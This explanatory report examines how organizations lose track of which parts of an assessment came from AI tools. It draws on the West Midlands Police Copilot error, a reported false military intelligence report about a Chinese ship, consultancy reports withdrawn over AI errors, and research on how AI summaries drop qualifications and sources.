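# Preserving the Provenance of AI-Generated Analysis in Organizations

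## What provenance means for an assessment made with AI

Provenance is the record of where a statement came from and what people and machines did to it along the way. In the art trade, it means the chain of owners that connects a painting to its painter. Organizations that act on written analysis need a similar record for claims, because the person making the decision has rarely seen the evidence. *AI and expertise*, an article by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret for them, because they cannot sit in on another country's policy meetings or watch its missile sites themselves.

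Anyone who delegates that much has reason to ask who, or what, did the work. A language model, a program that generates text in reply to a written request (the prompt), may now have done part of it, and the finished page can look the same as one written without it. An origin label is the visible sign, in words or data, that an AI system produced or shaped a statement. It can be a line of text, a content credential in the file (signed data recording how someone made and edited the file) or a watermark (a statistical pattern in generated text that software can detect). The source record is the full entry behind the label: the tool and its version, the prompt, the inputs, the checks someone made and the known limits.

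### From model output to decision

Suppose an energy ministry wants to know whether a neighbouring country will cut its gas exports this winter. An analyst asks a language model that can search the web. The answer is four paragraphs long, links to six articles, and ends with the conclusion that a cut by February is likely. At this point the provenance is nearly complete, because the prompt, the links and the answer are all in one window, and the analyst knows that no human has judged anything yet.

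The analyst copies two of the paragraphs into a draft, rewrites the opening, adds a figure from the ministry's own storage data and drops three of the links. A section head edits the draft and issues it as a finished report, with the ministry's crest and a reference number. The minister's private office shortens the report from nine pages to one. An adviser reads that page and tells the minister that "we" expect a cut by February. The minister orders extra shipments of liquefied gas at winter prices.

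Each of these moves is a handoff, any step where an assessment passes to a new document, person or organization. There are five between the model's window and the minister's order. By the last one, the adviser's "we" refers to a language model, an analyst who agreed with it and a section head who may never have known the model was involved.

Analysis lost some of its provenance long before language models. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an essay by practitioners who build AI-based intelligence programs, notes that the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed "do not travel with the document". A partial remedy is the source descriptor, a short account of what makes a source more or less credible. It might record that a journalist has a good record on pipelines but relied this time on one unnamed official. An AI tool also needs a descriptor,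 and its contents depend on what the tool did.

### Four things the machine may have done

Any one of the contributions below would justify the words "AI-assisted" on the ministry's report.

| Machine contribution | In the gas report | Typical error | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | Six articles selected out of thousands | An important source is missing | The search terms and the collection searched |
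| Summarizing sources | A long notice from the pipeline operator cut to one sentence | A qualification drops out, or an interpretation slips in | The original text |
| Drafting prose | The analyst's notes turned into paragraphs | The wording is firmer than the notes | The notes |
| Making the judgment | The conclusion that a cut is likely | The evidence does not support the conclusion | The evidence, and a person able to redo the reasoning |

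Errors in finding sources are the hardest to detect from the finished assessment, because a reader who sees six sound articles cannot tell that a seventh was missed. Agencies most want AI's help with this task where there is the most material to search. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief hopes AI will greatly speed up tasks that now take days or weeks.

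Summarizing can easily introduce interpretation. McMahon (2024) gives a hypothetical case in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*. A surveillance team reports that the subject of an espionage inquiry drove through stop lights, went the wrong way up a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. If a tool condenses this to "drove evasively", it has replaced three observations with a theory about the driver. *Analytic Standards* (2022), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires US analysts to keep underlying information apart from their own assumptions and judgments. If an analyst starts from a summary like that one, information and judgment are already mixed before the analyst writes anything.

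Drafting is even harder to separate from judging. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency's planned AI tools "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help draft key judgments, the headline conclusions of an intelligence report. A tool may not be able to draft a judgment without doing some of the thinking. If its draft reads "a cut is likely" rather than "a cut is possible", and the analyst leaves the word alone, the probability came from the tool. McMahon expects it to become increasingly difficult to separate what a tool suggested from what the analyst thinks. A claim that AI only drafted the text is easier to believe if the analyst wrote down a view before seeing the draft.

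The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, has tried to show the separation on the label itself. It labels its AI products "machine-generated GEOINT" (GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence). Its then director, Frank Whitworth, described the scheme in June 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the label includes a matrix showing whether the machine handled the dissemination of the image or its exploitation, which means working out what the picture shows. Software fills in the annotation from the details of each product. The agency did not release the template, so outsiders cannot tell how fine its distinctions are.

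Imagery is probably the easy case, because detecting an object and sending out the report can be separate steps in separate software. In a chat window, one prompt can produce all four contributions at once. A chatbot can even supply the judgment and then the official-looking format, as one did for a false report about a Chinese ship's cargo (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The label "AI-assisted" would have been true of that report, but it would be equally true of one in which AI had only corrected the spelling.

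### What readers use provenance for

The most immediate use of provenance is to help readers decide how much weight to give a statement. They can discount it, meaning give it less weight because of its source, only if they know the source. Whitworth justified NGA's label on the grounds that commanders, the defense secretary and the president should know that a product is machine-made so that they can assess it and perhaps ask further questions. How large the discount should be depends on how well the tool does the particular task, so a label alone does not settle it. A reader who discounts everything labeled "AI" may throw away good analysis.

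Provenance also makes checking possible. McMahon says any tool that analysts use in this way must cite source documents, so that the analyst can open the originals and recreate the finding, and must mark which words come directly from them. Suppose one of the six articles in the gas case concerned maintenance on a different pipeline. Someone with the links could discover this in ten minutes, but the adviser in the car, with one page and no links, could not.

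Provenance also matters for counting sources. Corroboration is support from a second source whose errors do not depend on the first. Suppose the finance ministry also predicts a cut by February, the odds of a cut were even before either report, and each ministry's report is right four times in five. If their errors are independent, agreement between them raises the probability of a cut to about 94 percent (0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04)). If the finance ministry's report only rewords the energy ministry's, the probability stays at 80 percent, however confident the minister feels on hearing it twice. Intelligence services call it circular reporting when one original report arrives by several routes and readers count it as several sources. The two cases look identical to the minister, who can tell them apart only with a record of the reports' origins.

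The last use comes when an assessment turns out to be wrong. The ministry then has to send a recall notice, which tells recipients that it has withdrawn an earlier report or that they should not rely on it. Knowing that the paragraph came from a language model helps explain the error, but the record must also show that the paragraph went into a one-page summary, who received the summary and what they decided based on it.

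McMahon argues that the human analyst must stay responsible for the assessment, and proposes amending the US analytic standards to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. CIA Director John Ratcliffe takes a similar position in the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). He promised to adopt new technology quickly and aggressively, but insisted that "only people can decide which path to follow".

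The principle is sound, but McMahon also notes that analysts may not know when or how an AI tool generated the findings they build on. The section head who signed the gas report is formally accountable for it, but cannot explain an AI tool's reasoning without knowing that one was used. The accountability McMahon wants therefore requires a record of who accepted the text at each handoff and what that person checked.

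### Why AI text strains older habits

Clumsy prose or a gap in the argument suggests to experienced readers that the author was rushed or lacked expertise, and prompts them to ask questions. Text from a language model gives few such signals, because it is about equally fluent whether the evidence behind it is strong or thin. McMahon cites experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which some knowledge workers improved their output with AI while others did worse, and many let the tool's judgment replace their own. The models in those experiments were far weaker than today's. Better models make fewer mistakes, but that may also make reviewers less alert, so it is hard to say whether the problem has grown or shrunk.

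Language models have made repeated analysis easier to produce and harder to spot. When an office used to copy another's report, the copy tended to carry traces of the original, such as a distinctive phrase, a misspelt name or the same odd rounding of a figure. A language model can reword a page in seconds and leave no such trace. The Cipher Brief essay on the intelligence cycle recommends something close to this as a service, with one body of analysis expressed differently for a finance chief worried about currencies and an operations director routing freight. Each gets a more useful document, but if they later compare notes, they may mistake the shared analysis for two independent ones.

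References are also somewhat less reliable than they were. A footnote in a report by a person usually implies that the author read the source. A language model can attach a genuine link to a claim that the linked page does not support, and the link looks just as trustworthy. Asking the model to explain itself does little to help. The same essay warns that a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of why it reached a conclusion, so a source record has to capture the prompt and inputs when the model is used.

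Another problem arises when many offices use the same model. Two ministries with separate staffs used to make at least partly different mistakes. If both now query the same model, a flaw in it can appear in both reports even if neither ministry copied the other and an investigator would find no contact between them. The person asking can also be a hidden common source. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI may give leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". A minister who asks how soon the neighbour will cut exports has already assumed that it will, and a later reader can see this only if the record includes the prompt.

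AI could also improve provenance, because work done in software can leave a log, which an analyst's private train of thought does not. *After the Intelligence Cycle* describes a system that records where each piece of information came from, how the software found it and what analysts then decided about it, so that a reader can trace the grounds for a judgment. The essay says its methods do not yet have a long track record. Such a log is also little help once someone pastes a paragraph into an email.

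### How far organizations use AI to draft analysis

In April 2026 Ellis disclosed that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and that it had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as written without human involvement. Defense One, whose reporter covered the speech, reported only that AI generated it. Neither account establishes whether AI also chose the sources or made the judgment. Ellis expects AI "coworkers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, and officers managing teams of AI agents within a decade.

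Other agencies are moving in the same direction. According to a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, and a CIA platform called OSIRIS summarizes open-source material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in June that staff use generative AI to help draft reports that Congress requires, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, lists tools it has in operation that summarize legislative mandates and staff survey answers.

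Figures from outside government are broader and less informative. Fortune (2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which 19.5 percent of US companies, and 36.1 percent of establishments with more than 250 employees, were using AI in May 2026. The survey counts AI use in general, so the share using it to draft analysis must be smaller, by an unknown amount.

Agencies are adopting AI tools faster than rules for using them. Federal News Network reported that the US intelligence agencies have a standard that covers how officers cite AI-generated reporting, but Ellis has said that analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's finding that different military and intelligence organizations used different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard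 for verifying AI-generated information. Most of the public evidence on how agencies use AI comes from officials' speeches, which tend to describe projects and ambitions. None of these sources gives a count of finished reports that contain machine-written text, and an agency that does not label such text would struggle to produce one.

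## Recent cases in which the AI origin was lost

There is no count of finished reports that contain machine-written text, so the evidence on how readers lose sight of AI's part in a document comes from individual failures that became public. The best documented is a British police force's report on a football match, because inspectors obtained the force's papers, watched recordings of its briefings and interviewed the people involved. A US military report about a Chinese ship came closer to doing serious harm, but the public account of it relies on anonymous sources. Shorter examples come from two consultancies.

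### West Midlands Police and a match that never took place

Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, hosted Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The city's safety advisory group brings together the council, the police, event organisers and others to discuss public safety and give advice. West Midlands Police briefed the group on the risks. The force expected protests and feared a repeat of the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. In British policing, a gold commander sets the strategy for an event, a silver commander turns it into a plan, and bronze commanders each run one part of the plan, such as intelligence.

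*Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) describes in detail what followed. It is a letter to the home secretary from Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, whose office inspects police forces in England and Wales. Cooke drew on about 200 documents and 20 interviews. He called his views preliminary and pointed out that he was inspecting a force, not investigating the conduct of individual officers.

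Some of the provenance was lost in ways that did not involve AI. On 1 October the force held a video call with the Dutch commanders who had policed the Ajax match. Nobody recorded the call, and the West Midlands officer on it threw away the handwritten notes after turning them into an email. By the time inspectors asked, the surviving documents and people's memories disagreed, and Cooke could not establish what the Dutch officers had said or how their British colleague had understood it.

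The silver commander briefed the advisory group in person on 7 October. Cooke judged that briefing materially accurate, apart from a discrepancy that another officer introduced about the number of flags burned in Amsterdam. Three days later the gold commander sent the group's chair a letter that contained inaccurate statements about the Maccabi fans. On 16 October officers briefed the group again, without repeating the letter's errors, and the group confirmed its advice that Maccabi supporters should get no tickets. The chair passed the advice to Aston Villa the same day.

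The false match entered the written record only after that. The ban had drawn heavy public criticism, and the chair asked the force for a written account of the information and intelligence behind its assessment, for a further meeting on 24 October. The silver commander wrote the report, apparently with approval from the most senior level of the force. One sentence gave Maccabi's most recent UK match as a game against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs played no such match. A member of the force later told inspectors "in clear terms" that the sentence came from a search using Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for fluent AI output with no basis in fact.

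The group had already decided to ban the fans when it received the report, so the hallucination did not cause the ban. The error could still have done damage, because the chair intended to use the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", which made the false match part of the case for keeping the ban. Cooke also reasoned that the report's inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they first recommended the ban. For the West Ham match, that could be true only if someone had already run the Copilot search by 16 October.

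A colleague could have asked where the match came from at one or more points between the search and the report reaching the advisory group. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure, but some of the report's contents did not pass through it, and the bronze commander for intelligence did not help prepare the report. The chair had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The group received a senior officer's report, and nothing in Cooke's account suggests that anyone told its members a search assistant had supplied part of it.

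The report then spread further than its author intended. An officer told inspectors that the force had drawn its main media messages from it, so the public was hearing claims that the force had not properly validated. Someone also leaked the report, and on 23 November *The Sunday Times* reported that the Dutch police did not recognise parts of it. Cooke was not surprised, because the silver commander had combined material from several sources and only some of it came from the call with the Dutch. A reader who cannot tell which sentences came from the Dutch police will check all of them with the Dutch police.

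### The denials

Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told inspectors that the force had not used AI tools to prepare the report. He repeated this on 6 January 2026 to the Home Affairs Committee, the group of MPs that oversees policing policy. The inspectors meanwhile had the contradictory account from inside his force. Later that month, Guildford wrote to the committee to apologise. He said he had believed the match came from a Google search until he learned after the hearing that it came from Copilot.

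If that explanation is right, the origin was lost as completely inside the force as outside it. The chief constable, who was answerable for the report, gave a firm but wrong answer about how his staff had made it. Almost twelve weeks passed between the report and Cooke's letter, and the inspectors eventually got the information from an interview. A short note beside the sentence, naming the tool and the date of the search, would have let the chief constable answer correctly the first time. Without such notes, a senior official may say that no AI was involved simply because nobody told them it was.

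### Eight inaccuracies, one of them linked to AI

Cooke listed eight inaccurate statements from the report of 24 October. He linked only the first to AI, so readers can roughly compare an AI error with more familiar kinds.

| What the force wrote | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 |
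| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force ran several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police described one flag pulled down; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
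| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report refers to one assault on one driver; people also damaged taxis and scooters |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal, apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

The figure of 5,000 officers shows how a number can lose its source without any software being involved. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that when they mentioned 5,000 officers on the call, they meant the number they understood had been on duty in Paris for a match played by Israel's national team. The figure seems to have been wrongly attributed to Amsterdam at some point between the call and the report, but with no recording or original notes, nobody can prove this. The force's own records of the briefing contain a third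 number, about 2,000, which matches neither the report nor what the Dutch commanders told the inspectors.

Most of the other distortions exaggerate real events. One assault was reported as several, and the account of the canal incident reversed the roles of victim and attackers. Nearly all of the distortions also make the fans look worse. Cooke concluded that the force had overstated the fans' part in the disorder and that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced its assessment. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, had told the Home Affairs Committee in December that the problem in Amsterdam had been "greatly exaggerated".

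Unlike the canal error, which exaggerated a real event, the West Ham sentence was not based on one, and taken alone it makes no claim about how the fans behaved. A colleague needed only a list of past fixtures and a reason to look to catch the West Ham error, whereas catching the canal error meant comparing the draft with the Dutch reports, which the force already held.

Cooke presented the eight statements as examples of the report's errors, not as a full count. No AI role has been reported for the other seven, but AI may still have been involved, because nobody has published a history of each sentence. Still, an origin label on the Copilot result would have warned readers about only one of the eight. Whether a person or an AI wrote the other seven, someone had to check them against the sources.

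### What changed in policing

The force has since barred the use of AI in similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The ban addresses errors like the West Ham one if staff comply and recognise when they are using AI. Many search tools now put an AI-generated answer above the ordinary results, and an officer could copy it without realising that it came from AI.

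The inspectorate published its full report in September 2026, under Cooke's successor, Michelle Skeer. Most of the report concerns the weak legal framework for safety at public events. The inspectorate calls for a government review and makes 36 further recommendations, some of which deal with AI. It recommends that the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, update its guidance on managing intelligence to cover AI. It also recommends that chief constables apply robust quality checks to any intelligence product or risk assessment made with AI, and that the UK Resilience Academy, a government training body, issue new guidance for safety advisory groups by the end of 2026. Under that guidance, event organisers and group members should declare where they have used AI tools and treat AI-generated material as always needing human verification.

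The declaration rule would have helped in Birmingham if the person who ran the search was the silver commander or had told the silver commander about it. If the sentence reached the author as ordinary research, the author would have had nothing to declare. The verification rule has the same weakness, because it applies only to material that people know is AI-generated. A rule that someone must verify every factual claim in a risk assessment would have covered all eight errors. It would also take much more staff time, which is presumably why the inspectorate applied the stricter rule only to AI material.

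The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which handles the most serious complaints against police in England and Wales, has opened a gross misconduct investigation into Guildford and three other officers and staff. Police Professional reported that it was still under way in September. The investigation is not a finding against any of the four.

### The report about a Chinese ship

CNN first reported the second case on 18 September 2026, in the article by Lillis and Cohen. The article relies on four unnamed people familiar with the episode, who said it happened in the spring, during the US war with Iran.

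Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells the sequence most fully. Intelligence about a ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

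At the first step, the analyst knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo. After the second, readers across the military had what looked like an ordinary intelligence report, the kind they were used to trusting. Because real signals intelligence had gone into the chatbot, an officer who asked what the report was based on could have received a true and reassuring answer. But the weak point was the inference from that intelligence to the conclusion, and a list of sources does not show who or what made the inference.

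US forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quotes the technology site Ars Technica's description of the episode as a case of "a hallucinating AI". It also repeats CNN's statement that it could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. "Hallucination" may be the wrong word. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so the system may have drawn a bad inference from an ambiguous entry on a real manifest, which is a different fault from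 inventing a football match. Checking that every cited document exists would catch the invented match but not the bad inference.

### How far to trust the ship story

No official confirms the story in any of these accounts. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story, reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Chinese reactions Feng reports are from academic analysts. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, warned about putting speed ahead of verification, but he was commenting on CNN's story and had no independent knowledge of the event.

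Many outlets carried the news, but all of them were repeating CNN. CNN's four sources may not be independent either, since they could all have learned of the episode from the same internal review, and they did not all vouch for every detail. *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), a post on the technology news site Slashdot, reproduces several of CNN's paragraphs, which show who said what. Later versions, including The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, changed some of the details within two days.

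| Detail | CNN's text, as quoted by Slashdot | A later version |
|---|---|---|
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four sources | All four sources (Ynet) |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and one other source | The two other sources (The Jerusalem Post) |
| Who discovered the use of AI | Officials examining the report | A special operations analyst (The Jerusalem Post) |
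| Who misidentified the cargo | The chatbot | The analyst, in the web page's summary, though the article itself blames the chatbot (The Straits Times) |
| Who called the report "entirely false" | One source | CNN's "sources" (Feng) |

Most of these changes are small, but the third would change what people learn from the case. If the analyst who wrote the report had caught the mistake, the lesson would be that authors can check their own work. In CNN's version, other people caught it when the report had already circulated and the operation was almost under way.

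The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI already required its systems to be traceable, as Schuler notes, but a traceable system is little help once an analyst has moved its text into another document. More staff will soon be able to do what the analyst in this case did. Under its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon aims to put leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel" at every level of classification, according to a memo that The Jerusalem Post quotes via CNN.

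Ynet reports that a former senior official told CNN the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. If so, a reader who knew that the analyst had used an approved system would still have known little about whether to believe the result. Stopping the operation also did not by itself inform the report's other readers that the report was false.

### Two consultancies

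In 2025, Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the federal employment department on the computer system behind Australia's welfare penalties. After the department published it, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that do not exist. In October the department replaced it with a corrected version, where Deloitte first disclosed that it had used a generative AI model. The firm agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000, and the department said that the recommendations had not changed. Anyone who had downloaded the first version still had a document with false references and no disclosure that AI had been used.

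KPMG published a report on how businesses use AI, with case studies that contained numerous AI-generated errors and false claims. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI text, found them, and KPMG withdrew the report after the *Financial Times* covered the findings, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). In both cases, the client or reader relied on the firm's name in place of a check they might otherwise have made.

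### What discovered failures can and cannot show

An origin label is supposed to prompt a reader to check, but there is no sign that one did so in any of these cases. In Birmingham and Australia, outsiders challenged the contents first, and the use of AI came out weeks or months later. In the ship case, officials seem to have found the false claim and its origin in the same examination, so it is impossible to tell whether learning of the chatbot's involvement alone would have stopped the operation.

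The errors that came to light were also easy to expose. A journalist or academic can establish in minutes that a football match or a book does not exist, but overconfident wording or a missing source is harder for an outsider to check. Outright inventions therefore probably make up a smaller share of AI errors than the public cases suggest.

These cases also came to light because somebody had a strong reason to look. The ticket ban caused an international row, and journalists, MPs and inspectors examined the force's report far more closely than an ordinary risk assessment. Without the row, there might have been no false match to find, because the chair asked for the written report in response to the criticism. Routine documents rarely get this much scrutiny. It is unclear how the Pentagon checks the accuracy of the reports to Congress that it drafts with AI, and an error in one of them might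 go unnoticed unless a sceptical committee aide had time to look for it.

This makes it impossible to estimate how common the problem is. If one failure in ten becomes public, four known cases imply about forty. If one in a thousand does, they imply about 4,000, and these cases don't show which figure is closer. They also don't show whether AI makes reports less accurate overall, because nobody investigates an unlabeled report that AI helped to get right. To measure the rate, an organization would have to pick finished reports at random, including ones that nobody has complained about, and trace their statements back to where they came from.

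## How the origin label disappears when text is forwarded, summarized and briefed

Suppose the analyst in the gas example had put a label above the two paragraphs from the language model: "Conclusion drafted by an AI tool from six articles, not yet checked." The text goes through five handoffs before it reaches the minister. If people keep the label at 80 percent of handoffs, it has about a 33 percent chance of reaching the minister (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). For a 90 percent chance, they would have to keep it at about 98 percent of handoffs. This assumes that the handoffs are independent and that nobody restores a lost label. The second assumption is fairly safe, because a person who receives unlabeled text has no reason to think anything is missing.

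These survival rates are invented, because there seem to be no measurements from a working ministry. Researchers have measured several factors that would affect the rates, mostly in online experiments and tests on language models. For the other factors, we have only reasoning based on how offices and software work.

### Pasting into a new document

The analyst first copies two paragraphs from the chat window into a draft. This transfers the words and perhaps the formatting, but not the prompt, the model's version or the date of the search. Any content credential is also lost, because it is attached to a file and the analyst has copied only text. A watermark survives pasting because it is in the wording, though later editing can destroy it.

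This loss follows from how the formats work, so an experiment is hardly needed to show it. How often it happens depends on how often staff copy passages instead of forwarding whole files, and anyone who writes a report from several sources has to copy passages.

A typed label survives pasting only if the analyst selects it with the text. A label on a line above the text is easy to miss, particularly for a colleague who wants only the second paragraph. A label worded into the sentence, as in "an AI search suggests that a cut is likely", is harder to omit when copying, but the next editor may cut it to shorten the sentence.

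### Rewriting in one's own words

Rewriting removes phrases that a reader might have recognized as a chatbot's. It also affects the writer's memory of where an idea came from, which psychologists call source memory and distinguish from memory of the idea itself. On the leading account, people infer the source from what else they remember, such as what the page looked like, where they were or how much effort the thought took. People remember the effort of putting an idea into their own words, so the idea can later feel like their own.

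In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues tested this with 184 people. Participants thought up short solutions to problems such as plastic in the oceans, using a chatbot for half of the solutions. They then wrote a sentence about each solution, again using the chatbot for half. A week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether the idea and the wording were their own or came with AI support. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers.

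| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92% | 92% |
| With chatbot | Participant alone | 38% | 79% |
| Participant alone | With chatbot | 64% | 80% |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79% | 89% |

The second row corresponds to an analyst who rewrites a chatbot's conclusion. Only 38 percent of answers were correct, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, so people usually claimed the chatbot's idea as their own. Their confidence in these answers averaged 80 out of 100, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

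The participants produced 40 minor ideas in little more than an hour and had no reason to keep track of them. An analyst who had spent two days on gas exports would probably remember better after a week than they did. But questions about a real report may come months later, as they did in Birmingham, when the analyst has written many others. If an office asks authors to declare their AI use only at the end of a project, some will unintentionally give wrong answers.

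### Cutting nine pages to one

The minister's private office has to reduce nine pages to one, which involves what James March and Herbert Simon called uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958), a founding text of organization theory. Someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on the inference instead of the evidence. The recipient can no longer check the reasoning and has to trust the person who did it, which gives that person influence over the decision.

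Uncertainty absorption is a normal part of a large organization, which works only if people at each level accept conclusions from the level below. But the evidence and the doubts about it tend not to be passed on with those conclusions. In the gas case, uncertainty was first absorbed in the chat window, when the AI turned six articles into "a cut by February is likely". The analyst received an inference and some links, and may be the last person in the chain who knows it was an inference.

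Words that describe a source are also easy to drop. Some languages grammatically require speakers to mark whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. In English this is optional, so a writer can shorten "An AI tool that read six articles judged a cut likely" to "A cut is likely", which saves seven words and is still grammatical.

Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, draws this comparison with grammar and measures how well such words survive when a language model shortens the text. Kwon wrote 60 claims and stated the standing of each, for example that it was an unconfirmed rumor. One version gave the standing in a bracketed aside, and the other used labeled fields, with the claim, its source, its certainty and its date on separate lines. A model then compressed a batch of eight notes into either 25 or 12 words. A blind judge, also a language model, saw only the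 result and decided whether the claim appeared as fact, appeared with a qualification or was missing.

Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the qualification for 14 percent of the bracketed notes and 30 percent of the labeled ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it for 41 and 56 percent, respectively. With a 25-word limit, Haiku stated 28 percent of the bracketed claims as plain fact, compared with 11 percent of the labeled ones. Lengthening the bracketed aside did not help.

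Of the research on summarizing, this study comes closest to testing origin labels, but it differs from the ministry's case in two ways. First, its word limits were extreme. The strongest model in Kwon's early trials lost nothing under looser limits, so a good model that cuts nine pages to one might well keep a label. Second, the test was lenient, because any sign of doubt counted as success. A digest that kept "reportedly" would have passed, although its reader would not learn that a machine had made the claim. Kwon also worked alone and used models from one family both to compress and to judge, though 50 results checked by hand supported the same conclusion.

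A smaller trial by Kwon suggests that repairing the text partway through may achieve little. A model restored dropped qualifications to eight of ten notes, but the next compression removed them again, so the final result did not change for any of these notes.

### Scope and attribution in AI summaries

Most experiments on AI summaries have looked at related losses, such as the loss of limits on what a finding covers. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The four older models summarized 100 abstracts from science journals and 100 from medical journals, while the six newer models summarized only the medical abstracts. Some of the models also summarized 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as overgeneralized if it dropped the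 limits on whom a result applied to, changed a finding from the past tense to the present, or turned it into a recommendation, when the original had not done so.

In one case, the original reported that two specified weekly doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses and the 26-week period, and added safety to the conclusion.

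Across all models, summaries of abstracts had about twice the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the abstracts themselves. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized most, in 26 to 73 percent of cases depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of the full articles with summaries that experts had written for other doctors, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

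The percentages include some mild changes, such as "surgery was associated with less cancer" becoming "surgery is associated with less cancer." These count as much as the diabetes example, so the share of summaries that could mislead a doctor must be lower. But even a change of tense removes a clue to provenance, because the past tense suggests that the claim comes from a particular study of particular people. A reader of the present-tense version has one less reason to ask which study it was.

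For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers. These were missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*.

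Gemini raised the average, with a significant sourcing problem in 72 percent of its answers, compared with fewer than 25 percent for each of the other three products. If all four answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 17 percent. Some of the errors credited a broadcaster with an incorrect claim, which can do more harm than omitting the source, because readers trust the claim as they would trust the broadcaster.

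### Whether newer models do better

The broadcasters' study shows the clearest sign of improvement. On questions about BBC content, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in a February 2025 BBC study to 37 percent later that year, as the security industry association ASIS noted. Peters and Chin-Yee, however, found that most of the newer models they tested overgeneralized more than the older ones.

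*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) examined how sure a text sounds after a language model rewrites it. Five models paraphrased single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, rewrote the scientific ones as news, or simplified the medical ones for patients. In one example, a radiologist had named a lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

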